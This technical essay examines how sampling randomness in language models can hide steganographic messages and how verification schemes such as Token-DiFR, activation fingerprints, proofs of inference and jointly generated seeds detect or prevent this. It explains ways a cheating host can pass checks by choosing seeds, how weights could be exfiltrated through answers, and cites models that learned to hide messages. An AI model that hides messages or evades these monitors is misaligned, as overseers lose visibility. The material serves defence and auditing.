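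This method fails on predictable text, because redrawing a word like "Obama" almost always gives the same word again. In Kaptchuk and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, redrawing one token at a time failed every time they tried to hide a 16-byte message. Redrawing longer stretches with enough entropy worked, but required 500 to 3,000 tokens of text, depending on the settings. A method near the capacity limit, hiding 1.65 bits per token, would need about 78 tokens for the same message.

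Retries matter mainly because nearly everyone can use them. A company that builds on a recent Claude model can't set a seed or a temperature, but it can resend a prompt until an answer encodes the bits of its hidden message, then publish that answer.

### When the seed is the message

Mächtle and colleagues showed in June 2026 that a sender can hide a message in a language model's text without a special sampler. The sender encrypts a 32-bit message, uses the result as the seed and generates an ordinary answer with llama.cpp. The receiver recovers the seed from the text.

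This is possible because every token narrows down the random number used to choose it. "Cloudy" shows that the number lay between 0.5 and 0.8, which rules out about 70% of all seeds. The next word rules out most of the rest, and a graphics chip can check all 4.3 billion candidates in seconds. The receiver needs the same model and settings to work out which range of numbers corresponded to each token.

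The team tested this on six open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters and five kinds of text. Each answer had at most 500 tokens, and the receiver knew the prompt. The search recovered 634 of 750 seeds (84.5%), and successful searches took 34 seconds on average. The last column of the table shows the share of tokens where one candidate had nearly all the probability.

| Kind of text | Seeds recovered | Tokens with no real choice |
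|---|---|---|
| News in English | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| News in German | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| Stories | 92.7% | 3.9% |
| Answers to biomedical questions | 80.0% | 8.1% |
| Program code | 56.7% | 24.4% |

Code did worst because its brackets, keywords and indentation are so predictable that they fit almost any seed. In 72 of the 116 failures, the search ended without finding a unique seed, typically because the text held too little information. In the other 44, the search ran out of time because the receiver sees letters rather than tokens and has to try different ways of splitting the text into tokens, such as reading "Hello" as one token or as "Hell" followed by "o".

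Keeping the prompt secret gave only weak protection. Without the prompt, the receiver can only estimate the boundaries, so even the right seed misses some tokens, but it matches noticeably more than any other seed. Running the model with an empty prompt worked as well as guessing the real one. Accuracy was close to zero at 100 tokens and reached 100% by 600 to 800 tokens for most combinations of model and subject. Each percentage is based on ten texts or fewer, and the settings were favourable, with a temperature of 1.1 and no top-p cut-off. For two of the models, the receiver never recovered a seed from code.

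Temperature mattered more than any other setting. In a smaller search across a million candidate seeds, again without the prompt, the team recovered none of the seeds at a temperature of 0.1, between 42% and 46% at 0.7, and between 66% and 74% at 1.1. At a low temperature, the most likely token has almost all the probability, so nearly every seed would have produced the same text.

A message hidden in the seed can carry only 32 bits per answer, however long the answer is, while a 500-token answer could carry 825. That's still enough to pick one of many prearranged instructions or point to a public file. Every text from llama.cpp's random sampler has a seed, and an encrypted message looks like any other seed, so someone who recovers the seed can't tell whether it contains a message.

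The experiments matter more for ordinary seeds, which carry no hidden message. A host that uses 32-bit seeds should assume that outsiders with the same model can recover them from published text, even if the system instruction is hidden. Recovering a seed also exposes anything else the host used it for and any secrets derived from it. Mächtle and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Meteor, Discop and similar methods, whose security depends on a secret seed.

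The same weakness can help an investigator. If a host kept no record of its seeds, she can search for one that reproduces the disputed answer. As with a recorded seed, a complete match on a long answer is strong evidence that the model wrote exactly those words, so a short seed acts as an unintended watermark. But the match doesn't identify the host, because if the model is open, anyone could have run it to produce the text. A failed search proves little, especially when the answer is code.

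A host can't offer this kind of evidence only to investigators, because anyone else could also find a seed that short. A long seed kept in a protected log serves investigators better.

### Defences

Outsiders can't find a long secret seed by trying every possibility. Mächtle and colleagues' chip needed about 12 seconds to try all 32-bit seeds when the prompt was unknown. At that speed, trying all 128-bit seeds would take about two trillion times the age of the universe. This protection requires a generator that uses all 128 bits, and PyTorch's Mersenne Twister doesn't. A long seed also doesn't stop a sender who chooses it herself. She can agree on 96 of the bits with the receiver beforehand and put her message in the other 32.

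Taking the choice away from the sender is more effective. Hopper and colleagues note that a warden who could replace every message with a fresh draw would destroy any hidden information. Nobody can do this with human letters, but a machine outside the sender's control could supply a language model's random numbers. Someone would then have to check that the sampler used them. Replaying the draws can greatly reduce how much information the sender can hide, but some could still get through because rounding leaves a few draws open to dispute. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the random draws, but also the variety of the answers and any watermark based on keyed sampling.

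Limiting retries reduces how much a customer can hide in each answer by redrawing until one fits her message. If she gets at most eight answers to a question, each one she publishes carries no more than three bits. She can still send a long message over many answers, since a million of them at three bits each carry up to 375 kilobytes. She can also avoid the limit by opening more accounts or running an open model herself. The limit doesn't affect the host, which can discard drafts before anyone sees them.

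A trusted program could reword every answer before it leaves the server, to disrupt any hidden message. More crudely, wartime censors sometimes deleted harmless-looking sentences at random in case they carried a message. Many methods of hiding messages are fragile enough for such changes to work. Yan and Murawaki (*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, 2025) found that between 5% and 10% of 128-bit messages came out wrong even when the text was unaltered, because the receiver's software had split it into different tokens. For instance, it might read "nobody" as one token when the sender's model had written "no" and "body".

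Defenders can't rely on this fragility, however. Hopper and colleagues proved that a message can survive a warden whose edits stay within known limits. Differences between the sender's and receiver's computers also break many exact methods, but *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) shows that a sender can design around them. Thorough rewording should remove much more than light edits do, though Mächtle and colleagues did not test its effect on seed recovery. It takes extra computing and may introduce mistakes into an answer about insurance cover. It would also remove most text watermarks, so the rewording program would have to add the watermark itself.

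None of these measures deals with messages hidden in the meaning of the text. If the engineer and her accomplice have agreed that "call us on Tuesday" means yes and "call us on Thursday" means no, she can put the day into the chatbot's instructions. She then doesn't need to tamper with the random numbers, and a careful rewording will keep the day because a customer would need it. The timing of an answer can also carry a message, as Hopper and colleagues observe about email.

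The model itself may also send hidden messages. Mächtle and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuned models secretly passed on information from their prompts, and others in which models working together began hiding messages because of badly designed rewards. A trained model can encode such a message in the probabilities it assigns, before the sampler draws anything. An auditor who verified every random number would find no fault with the draws, and would have to look for the leak in the model's training and the content of its answers.

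## Checking that the draws were honest

Suppose an evaluator chooses the seed for a test of the insurer's chatbot, and the host returns the answers. She can't tell from reading them whether the host used her seed. A 20-token passage with the entropy of the weather example contains about 33 bits of choice, so roughly 9 billion different passages would be about equally typical of the model. A host could pick one that carries a message or makes the model look safer, and it would still look normal. But only one passage is consistent with both her seed and the model's probabilities, apart from a few close variants that differ because of rounding.

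Karvonen and colleagues built a test on this idea in November 2025 and called it Token-DiFR, for "token divergence from reference". The checker needs the seed, the full input, the settings, the sampling code and her own copy of the model. She then works through four steps:

1. She feeds the prompt and the finished answer to her copy of the model. It computes the scores for every position in one pass, typically three to five times faster than writing the answer.
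2. At each position, she regenerates the Gumbel noise from the seed, adds it to the scores, and finds the token that she would have drawn.
3. She measures how far the host's token falls short of hers.
4. She caps the largest gaps, so that one freak token can't dominate, and averages the gaps over many tokens.

If $\hat t$ is her token, $t$ the host's, $z$ the raw scores and $g$ the noise, the gap is

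$$\delta=(z_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(z_t+T g_t)$$

The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same. A mismatch doesn't affect later positions, because the checker feeds in the host's tokens.

The table works through one draw in the weather example at temperature 1, using the same four random numbers as the first section (0.62, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.20). It again uses logarithms of the probabilities in place of the raw scores.

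| | sunny | cloudy | rainy | windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the probability | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.90 | −3.00 |
| Noise from the seed | 0.74 | 0.09 | 2.25 | −0.48 |
| Total | 0.04 | −1.12 | 0.35 | −3.47 |
| Gap if the host wrote this word | 0.31 | 1.47 | 0 | 3.82 |

The checker would have drawn "rainy". For the host to have drawn "sunny" honestly, its ratio of the probability of "sunny" to that of "rainy" must have been $e^{0.31}$, or about 1.4, times the checker's. For "windy" the factor is about 46. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly, only about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.15. In a long text, one gap as large as that for "sunny" could be bad luck, but frequent gaps of that size could not. If top-p had removed the host's word, the gap would be infinite before the cap.

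With inverse transform sampling, the checker instead asks how far the random number lies from the stretch belonging to the host's word.

### How well it works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 2,000 prompts and up to 512 tokens per answer. They report about a million tokens per configuration, although their tables list between 400,000 and 800,000. Some runs were honest but used different chips or software. Others had a deliberate fault, such as the wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1, or weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but changes the model.

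The paper reports that over 98% of tokens match exactly, and the honest runs in its tables range from 95% to almost 100%. Runs with the wrong seed still matched on 76 to 85% of tokens, because one token is usually so probable that almost any random number selects it. Measuring the size of the gaps is therefore more informative than counting matches. On Llama, the average gap was close to zero for honest runs, 0.04 with 4-bit weights and 0.51 with the wrong seed.

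An average gap of 0.04 is hard to detect from a single token, because individual gaps in the 4-bit run had a standard deviation of 0.21. Over 300 independent tokens, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 0.012, and 0.04 is more than three times that.

The next table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from the faulty run scores higher than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The "8-bit cache" run stored the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens less precisely.

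| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The test detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but it detects the small temperature change poorly when the honest runs come from a mix of chips. This is because an honest run on Nvidia's older A100 chips had an average raw gap of 0.02, while the average for the run with the wrong temperature rounds to zero. When the checker used the same chips and software as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

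An honest run of Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software had an average gap of 0.06, slightly larger than the gap with 4-bit weights. The team left that run out of its main results for this model because it considered differences of this size too large to count as noise. That is defensible, but an auditor then has to decide in advance which software counts as correct. Otherwise she might accuse an honest host that was only using different software.

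Detecting rare faults requires a different way of combining the gaps. In one experiment, the sampler ignored the model's probabilities in 1% of draws and picked one of the top two tokens at random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap didn't expose the fault, but a score based only on the largest gaps perfectly separated the faulty run from correct ones with 10,000 tokens.

Customers can already run a simpler version of this check on open models by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest host could pass this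 check by running the right model only when the temperature is zero.

### Checks that don't need the seed

Most customers can't get the seed, so they have to rely on other checks. The table compares what each one reveals about the draws.

| Check | What the host supplies | What it shows about the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Text | Whether the words are about as surprising as they should be |
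| Distribution tests | Many answers | Whether the odds are right on average |
| Activation fingerprints | Text and a few extra bytes per token | Nothing |
| Token-DiFR | Text, seed and sampling method | Whether each word fits the seed, apart from rounding |

Cross-entropy is the average surprise, $-\log p$, of the host's words under the checker's model. Many kinds of cheating leave this average unchanged. Honestly drawn weather words average 1.65 bits of surprise, but a host that wrote "sunny" 63% of the time and "rainy" the other 37% would get the same average.

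A host can also correct a suspicious average cross-entropy by changing the temperature. In the tests on Llama, 4-bit weights raised the average from 0.50 to 0.56 (in natural-log units) because the altered model chose unlikely words more often. Lowering the temperature to 0.89 reduced it to 0.46, and a detector that looked for unusually high values did little better than chance. The average Token-DiFR gap rose slightly, from 0.04 to 0.05, because the host was now using the wrong temperature as well as the wrong weights.

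Distribution tests compare more than one average. Karvonen and colleagues describe Model Equality Testing as checking whether a set of answers from the host differs from a trusted copy's set by more than chance would explain. A rank-based test from 2025 takes one answer per prompt from the host and about 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the host's answer among them by probability. If both use the same distribution, every rank is equally likely. This test couldn't reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from the original.

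Unlike replaying a seed, these tests can detect selection. If a host redraws once whenever "windy" comes up, the word's frequency falls from 5% to 0.25%, and a large enough sample will show it. But the tests can't confirm that any particular answer was drawn fairly, and they can't detect a hidden message if the hiding method leaves the distribution unchanged, as the best methods in the previous section do.

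Activation fingerprints check the model's internal calculations. For each token, a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the 128 largest in the final layer. Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the list of activations $a$ by a random matrix $P$ that both sides know. This leaves a short list, and the checker measures its distance from her own:

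$$d=\lVert Pa-P\hat a\rVert$$

Such random matrices roughly preserve distances, so two sets of activations that differ noticeably still differ after compression. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Neither method checks the sampler. A host can write whatever it likes, run the correct model over the finished text and send the fingerprints from that run. With false alarms limited to 1%, Activation-DiFR was no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed. It does make the host pay to run the correct model, which removes the main financial reason to substitute a cheaper one, but it doesn't stop a host from choosing the words.

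### Why the randomness has to be trusted

A perfect Token-DiFR score shows that a text fits the seed in the log, but not how that seed got there. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in a case where an attacker has taken over a company's server and is trying to smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of the logged answers and looks for tokens that don't fit their seeds.

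On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found that this method could limit the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the maximum, with a false alarm rate below 1%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. This overstates the benefit somewhat, because the one-day figure assumes that every byte of traffic could be stolen weights. Even without the method, a thief who kept to normal-looking text would be limited by the text's entropy, which was only about 0.4 bits per token for this model in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, compared with about 17 bits for a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

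The protection depends on an assumption about the random numbers, which Rinberg and colleagues spell out in an appendix. A trusted cryptographic generator must produce them, the sampler and the verifier must use the same ones, and the system must tie them to the request. The attacker must not be able to do any of the following:

- choose or influence the seed;
- steer the draws through temperature, top-k or top-p, which have to stay at settings fixed for the session;
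- restart the answer until a suitable draw appears, so the system must limit retries and let auditors count them.

Without this assumption, a cheating host can pass the check with a perfect score. It can hide a message by trying many seeds, as in the previous section, and then log the seed that produced the answer it sent. Every gap is zero because the sampler did use that seed. The host described in an earlier section, which redrew unsafe answers, would pass for the same reason.

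Tying the numbers to the request matters even if every seed is genuinely random. Otherwise, a host could collect a thousand random seeds and, for each request, use the one that produces the answer it prefers. If the host logs a separate hardware number for each draw, it doesn't need to search, because it can choose the text first and then log numbers that would have produced it.

The paper is inconsistent about who may set the seed. In its main threat model, outside attackers can choose the seeds in their requests, but the appendix rules this out. The paper's most general limit still holds if an outside accomplice knows the seed. But an accomplice who can choose it could look for seeds that put many draws close to a boundary between two tokens, where the verifier has to accept either. It is therefore safer to build the appendix's version, in which outsiders can't choose seeds.

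The verifier also needs complete logs, and the attacker must not know which answers the verifier will check. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one.

If a watermark computes the draws from a secret key, a verifier can't replay them without that key, and anyone who has the key can also forge the watermark. Rinberg and colleagues propose keeping a copy of the key on the verification server, which works if the company runs that server. An outside auditor would need either the key or a trusted service that computes the numbers.

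### How much can still get through

Even with a trusted seed, the checker has to tolerate some mismatches caused by rounding, and a cheating host can hide a message in them. Suppose the checker only counts mismatches and accepts any answer in which at most 2% of tokens differ from hers. The host can send information by choosing which tokens differ. For a long text, the most this can convey is

$$-0.02\log_2 0.02-0.98\log_2 0.98\approx0.113+0.029\approx0.14$$

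bits per token. A 500-token answer could then carry about 70 bits, compared with 825 bits at the weather example's entropy if nobody checked the draws.

This ceiling assumes that the host can put a mismatch anywhere, that rounding causes no mismatches, and that the accomplice has the model, the input and the seed, so she can see where the mismatches are. It also counts only the information carried by their positions. If the host could replace each mismatched token with any of 100,000 others, the choice of replacement would add as much as 0.33 bits per token of text, more than twice what the positions carry. Scoring the gaps prevents most of this, because a replacement chosen to carry a message will usually have a large gap.

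Rinberg and colleagues derive a tighter limit for a stricter check. If the verifier accepts a second token only when a draw falls very close to a boundary, and only 2% of draws do, the host can encode at most one bit in each of those draws. That averages 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token answer. The limit assumes that the host can't choose where the close draws occur and doesn't have time to search through many versions of the answer for one with unusually many of them. The 2% comes from ordinary prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts with more close draws.

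Hosted services may need a wider tolerance. Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers in a tree that branches wherever they differ. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. That overstates the agreement, because once an answer differs from all the others, every later point in it has only one continuation. With Llama 3.1 8B on the team's own machine, the figure was 99.8%.

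*EigenAI* (2026) suggests that some hosts could reduce the tolerance to zero. It describes a service that records the seed in a receipt and lets a checker reproduce the answer exactly. In 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips, the scores and tokens were identical every time. Scores from an A100 differed by about one part in ten million, so the checker needs the same type of chip. An exact match still doesn't rule out retries.

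Zhao and colleagues tested their method, CoRun, with random sampling at a temperature of 0.6. For 32 prompts on each of three models, it produced identical tokens and probabilities whether the server handled a prompt alone or in a batch of 32. This was a short test, since the answers had at most eight tokens. LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, could also help an auditor, who should get the same tokens by repeating its built-in recheck on the same set-up.

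### Proofs for people without the model

Every check that replays a seed requires a copy of the model. Customers of closed models don't have one, and they usually can't see the hidden instructions or the seed either, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. A cryptographic proof could help them. The host publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights, and then proves that those weights produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also reveals nothing about the weights except that they produced the answer.

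The main obstacle has been the time it takes to compute a proof. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate that zkLLM would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for one inference on a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own protocol took milliseconds, but it doesn't provide the full cryptographic guarantee.

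*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every step of generating a whole answer, including the random draws. On one graphics chip, a proof for 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B costs about 6.4 cents and takes 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same tokens.

Sable avoids rounding disputes by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The customer sends a random number, called a nonce, and a hash of the nonce, the model's commitment, the prompt and the settings becomes the seed. For each token, the system hashes the seed and the token's position to get a 30-bit number $u$. If $Z$ is the sum of the tokens' whole-number weights and $W_i$ the running total, the sampler must return

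$$t=\min\left\{i:W_i>\left\lfloor\frac{uZ}{2^{30}}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

This is inverse transform sampling in whole numbers. In the weather example, the weights would be 4,096, 2,458, 1,229 and 410. If $u$ is 62% of its maximum, the number to exceed is 5,079, and the result is "cloudy", as before. The proof also covers the rule for when to stop, so the host can't cut an answer short.

The whole-number model differs slightly from the original. Their most likely tokens match at 86.3% of positions, and it scores 81.8% instead of 83.2% on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. A host therefore has to serve this version to its customers, not just use it for proofs. Each proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. Sable also doesn't keep the weights secret, since someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct them all. For now, Sable suits auditors of open models,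 who could also use Token-DiFR with far fewer resources but would have to tolerate some mismatches.

Proofs for closed models are weaker on sampling. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but according to Solberg it doesn't check random draws. Song puts FlashProve's resource use at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

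Song's own system hides the weights, works with the ordinary floating-point model and checks a random sample of tokens against a sampling rule the host has committed to. By default, it accepts an answer even if just under half of its tokens break that rule. In a 500-token answer at 1.65 bits per token, those tokens could carry about 410 hidden bits. Lowering that limit to 10% of tokens would require about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Even for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, one proof took 450 seconds.

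Neither system fully solves the problem of retries. Song's design includes a nonce from the host, and it explicitly doesn't protect against a host that tries many nonces. In Sable the customer chooses the nonce, but the host could claim a fault and refuse to answer until she sends one that gives a result it likes. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals, or send the nonce only after the host has committed to answering.

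## Dividing control among developers, hosts, deployers and auditors

The uses of sampling randomness conflict with each other. A watermark needs a secret key, or strangers could forge it. An investigator can replay an answer only if someone recorded the random numbers used to generate it. Someone also has to make sure that the host can't choose those numbers, or it could hide messages or pick convenient answers. Customers want as few people as possible to read their conversations, but anyone with the seed, the prompt and the model can regenerate one. It would be unwise to give any single party everything these aims require, but cryptographers have long known how several parties can produce a random number that none of them controls.

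### An auditor who can replay a watermark can forge it

Suppose the insurer's chatbot uses a watermark based on Aaronson's rule, and the insurance regulator wants to check that the host drew a disputed answer honestly. She can't recompute the random numbers without the key, so the host gives it to her. One of her employees can then confirm, for instance, that the random numbers did select "grey" in the earlier weather sentence.

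The same employee could use the key to forge a 200-token letter in which the chatbot appears to refuse a valid claim. If four wordings would do equally well at 60 places in the letter, and she always picks the one with the highest number, those 60 tokens average about 2.08 each and the other 140 average 1, for an expected total of 265. The total has a standard deviation of 15, and the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is about 234, so the host's own detector would find the watermark in about 98% of such forgeries.

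The split key that Milis and colleagues propose doesn't solve this problem, because the regulator needs both halves to replay every draw.

### Tools for sharing control

One solution is for each party to contribute a share of the random number. If the host picks 0.81, the insurer 0.47 and the regulator 0.34, the shares add up to 1.62. Dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.62, which draws "cloudy" in the weather example. If at least one party picks its share uniformly at random between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the result is also uniform, whatever the others pick.

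This fails if anyone sees the other shares before choosing. The regulator could then pick 0.69 instead, which gives 0.97 and draws "windy". So each party first publishes a commitment, which is a hash of its share and some random digits called a salt. Without the salt, someone could find a short share by hashing every possibility. Once all the commitments are public, the parties reveal their shares and salts and check them against the hashes.

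The last party to reveal can cheat by refusing. She already knows the other shares, so she can work out the result and, if she dislikes it, claim that her connection failed. If everyone then starts again with new shares, refusing once raises her chance of "windy" from 5% to 9.75%. The parties could treat a missing share as a failed audit. Alternatively, a16z crypto's *public randomness and randomness beacons* describes a method in which everyone publishes a share and a deliberately slow calculation turns the shares into the result. Nobody can finish the calculation before the deadline for shares, so nobody can choose a share to get the result they want. However, a chatbot's customers would have to wait for the calculation.

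Jointly generated randomness doesn't have to be public. In *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper on adding random noise to statistics, the party that publishes the statistics picks a secret bit, flips a public coin with a verifier, and combines the secret bit with the coin's result. The verifier never learns the combined bit, which is unbiased even if the secret bit was not.

A verifiable random function takes a secret key and an input, and returns a number and a proof, with no exchange of shares. Anyone with the matching public key can use the proof to check the number, but only the holder of the secret key can compute the number for another input. *Biscotti* (2018), a system for training models across many computers, uses such a function to pick committees. Each input has only one valid number, so the key holder can't choose the number for a given input. But she can compute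 the numbers in advance, and if she can also pick the input, she can try inputs until she gets a number she likes.

Such a function would let the regulator replay the watermark without being able to forge it at will. The host would apply the function to the last four tokens and expand the result into a number for each candidate. After a dispute over a 500-token answer, the host would give the regulator 500 results with their proofs. She could then replay every draw in that answer, but in a new text she would know the numbers only where four tokens in a row repeated a sequence from an earlier audit. Over many audits she would collect the numbers that follow common phrases, so the host should change the key occasionally. The host would also still have to run the detector, because checking a new text requires the secret key. SynthID-Text and TextSeal, as published, use ordinary keyed functions,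 which don't provide proofs.

A public randomness beacon publishes a new random number at fixed times. The best known is drand, which a group of organisations called the League of Entropy runs jointly. One of its networks produces a number every three seconds. According to *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026), nobody can predict a number or replace it with another valid one unless enough of the operators conspire. The US standards agency NIST also runs a beacon, which publishes a number every minute, but its users have to trust a single agency.

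A beacon can't supply a chatbot's seeds by itself, because its numbers are public, so anyone with the model could work out the answers. The parties must also agree in advance which beacon round to use. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which uses random challenges to decide which parts of a model's calculation to check, warns that a company free to choose among past rounds can search for one it likes.

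Secure hardware can keep the seed from the company that owns the server. The chip loads the sampling program into a protected area of memory, hashes it, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer installed. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected program's hash. The program can then generate seeds where the host can't reach them. This is fast, but Song objects that it shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware and ties the service to particular chips. A host that can see the answers could also restart the program until it gets one it likes, unless the chip keeps a counter that survives a restart.

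A sealed seed log requires fewer resources than the other tools. The host records a salted hash of each seed and reveals the seed only if there is an investigation. Rinberg and colleagues suggest combining the hashes into a tree with a single hash at the top. Other systems keep copies of the hashes they receive and regularly check that the old entries are still there, so an intruder would have to alter many systems at once. The log proves that nobody changed a seed after it was recorded, but a host could still try a thousand seeds and record only the one it prefers.

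### Proposals for language models

Researchers have published few designs for sharing control of a language model's random draws. They more often use random numbers that no single party controls to choose what to inspect. For example, *VeriLLM* (2025) hashes the commitments of all the computers that ran a model and uses the result to choose which positions in their calculations to check.

In Sable, Solberg's proof system, the customer's nonce determines the seed, which lets the customer choose the seed instead of the host. Sable is meant for open models, and the customer has to see the full input to check the proof. She could therefore run the model herself with different nonces until the output included a false promise of flood cover, and send the host only the nonce that produced it. If this mistake occurs once in a thousand answers, she needs about 1,000 tries, but the host's log will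 contain only one ordinary request.

*LatticeGen* (2023) gives the customer even more control. The server sends her the probabilities and she draws the tokens herself, which helps hide the text from the server. With 100,000 candidate tokens at two bytes each, each distribution takes 200 kB, so a 500-token answer would require at least 100 MB. The probabilities would also help a competitor copy a closed model.

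Song's system adds a secret sampling key that the host has committed to, so the customer can't search offline for a nonce that produces a favorable output. The host can still do this search because it has the key and contributes its own nonce.

In *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar (2026) propose a blockchain on which computers earn rewards by answering questions with a public model. A verifiable random function produces the random number for each draw from a seed and the step number. The seed comes from a hash of inputs that include the previous block, the question and the computer's public key. In a test with GPT-2, this function and the other bookkeeping took 0.74% of the total time, which included creating cryptographic proofs of the whole calculation. The share would be higher on an ordinary server without those proofs. The proposal also leaves a gap, because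 computers that submit answers outside the competition for a block may choose the seed themselves.

Rinberg and colleagues keep a secret key on a separate server inside the company. That server uses the key to turn each seed into a longer one before the model's server receives it. In a stricter version, the separate server sends the random numbers one token at a time. This protects an honest company from an intruder on its model servers, but it doesn't protect customers from the company.

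### One request from start to finish

The protocol below is a worked example that combines these tools for the insurer's chatbot. Nobody appears to have built or tested this exact combination. The host runs an open model, and the regulator is the auditor.

| When | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9:00 | Host | Registers hashes of the weights, sampling code and settings with the regulator, and gives the regulator and the insurer the public key of its verifiable random function |
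| Before 9:00 | Insurer | Picks a 256-bit secret $d$ and registers hashes of $d$ and of the chatbot's standing instructions |
| 9:00 | Beacon | Publishes the number $b$ in a round that everyone agreed on in advance |
| Request 4,117 | Insurer | Sends the request number, the full input, a nonce computed from $d$, and a signature |
| Request 4,117 | Host | Computes the seed, writes the answer, and returns it with a signed receipt |
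| Midnight | Host | Sends the regulator the day's number of requests and one hash that covers all the receipts |

Let $F$ be a pseudorandom function, and $V_k$ the verifiable random function with the host's secret key $k$. For request $i$, the insurer computes the nonce $n_i$, and the host computes the seed $s_i$ and the random number $u_{i,t}$ for token $t$:

$$n_i=F(d,i),\qquad s_i=V_k(b,i,n_i),\qquad u_{i,t}=\frac{F_{64}(s_i,t)}{2^{64}}$$

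Here $F_{64}$ means the first 64 bits of the result. If $u_{i,t}$ is 0.62, the host writes "cloudy". A sampler based on the Gumbel-max trick would also feed each candidate into $F$.

The receipt contains the request number, the nonce, the seed and its proof, salted hashes of the input and the answer, and the software version and chip type. Each receipt is about 350 bytes, so receipts for a million requests a day take up about 350 MB. The insurer keeps the conversations, and the regulator receives only hashes of them, which reveal nothing about what customers wrote.

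Suppose the customer complains about answer 4,117. The insurer gives the regulator $d$ and the conversation, and the host provides the day's receipts. The regulator then makes these checks:

1. She hashes $d$ and the standing instructions, compares the results with the morning's entries, and recomputes the nonce.
2. She checks the proof of the seed with the host's public key.
3. She confirms that the midnight hash covers the receipts and that every request number appears exactly once.
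4. She feeds the conversation to her own copy of the model and uses the seed to check each token, as in the test by Karvonen and colleagues.

She also checks a random sample of other conversations. A beacon round after midnight determines the sample, so neither she nor the host can choose it.

A watermark changes the protocol because its detector has only the text, not the seed of the original request. The numbers for marked tokens therefore have to come from a key and the preceding tokens. The host can register a second verifiable random function to generate them. The function's input should include a beacon number published after registration. Otherwise, a host could try a million keys before registering one and fix the outcomes of about 20 fifty-fifty choices in advance. The seed $s_i$ supplies the numbers for the remaining draws, such as those where a context repeats. With a two-key watermark,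 the seed should also determine which key applies to each token, or the host could hide a message in its choice of key.

### What a dishonest party could do

A dishonest host can't choose the seed, because only one seed is valid for its key, the beacon number and the insurer's nonce, and it registered the key before it knew the other two. The usual definition of a verifiable random function guarantees random-looking results only if the key holder generated the key honestly, so the protocol needs the stricter "unbiasable" kind that Wong and colleagues require.

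The host knows the seed as soon as the request arrives, so it can read the answer before deciding whether to send it. If the host claims a fault, the insurer resends request 4,117 with the same number and nonce. This keeps the seed the same, so the host gains nothing by claiming a fault. The host can refuse to answer, but the insurer can count refusals. If the host ignores the seed and writes something else, it risks failing a later check. It could still hide about 10 bits in a 500-token answer by exploiting rounding, or send a message through the timing of its answers.

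A dishonest insurer can't search for a favourable nonce on its own computers, because it doesn't know the host's secret key and it committed to its nonces that morning. It can ask the same question twenty times and publish the answer it prefers, but the receipts will show twenty requests. The regulator would miss some of them if the insurer spread its requests over several accounts or hosts, so she has to know which accounts belong to it. The insurer might also refuse to hand over an embarrassing conversation. Karamuk and colleagues treat an item that someone fails to open as a failed check, and the regulator should do the same. Giving customers a copy of the receipt would also help, because it is better evidence than a screenshot.

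A dishonest regulator can't influence the seeds, forge the host's signature or compute future random numbers. She could leak the conversations she inspects or lie about the results of her checks, but anyone with the same records and model could repeat those checks.

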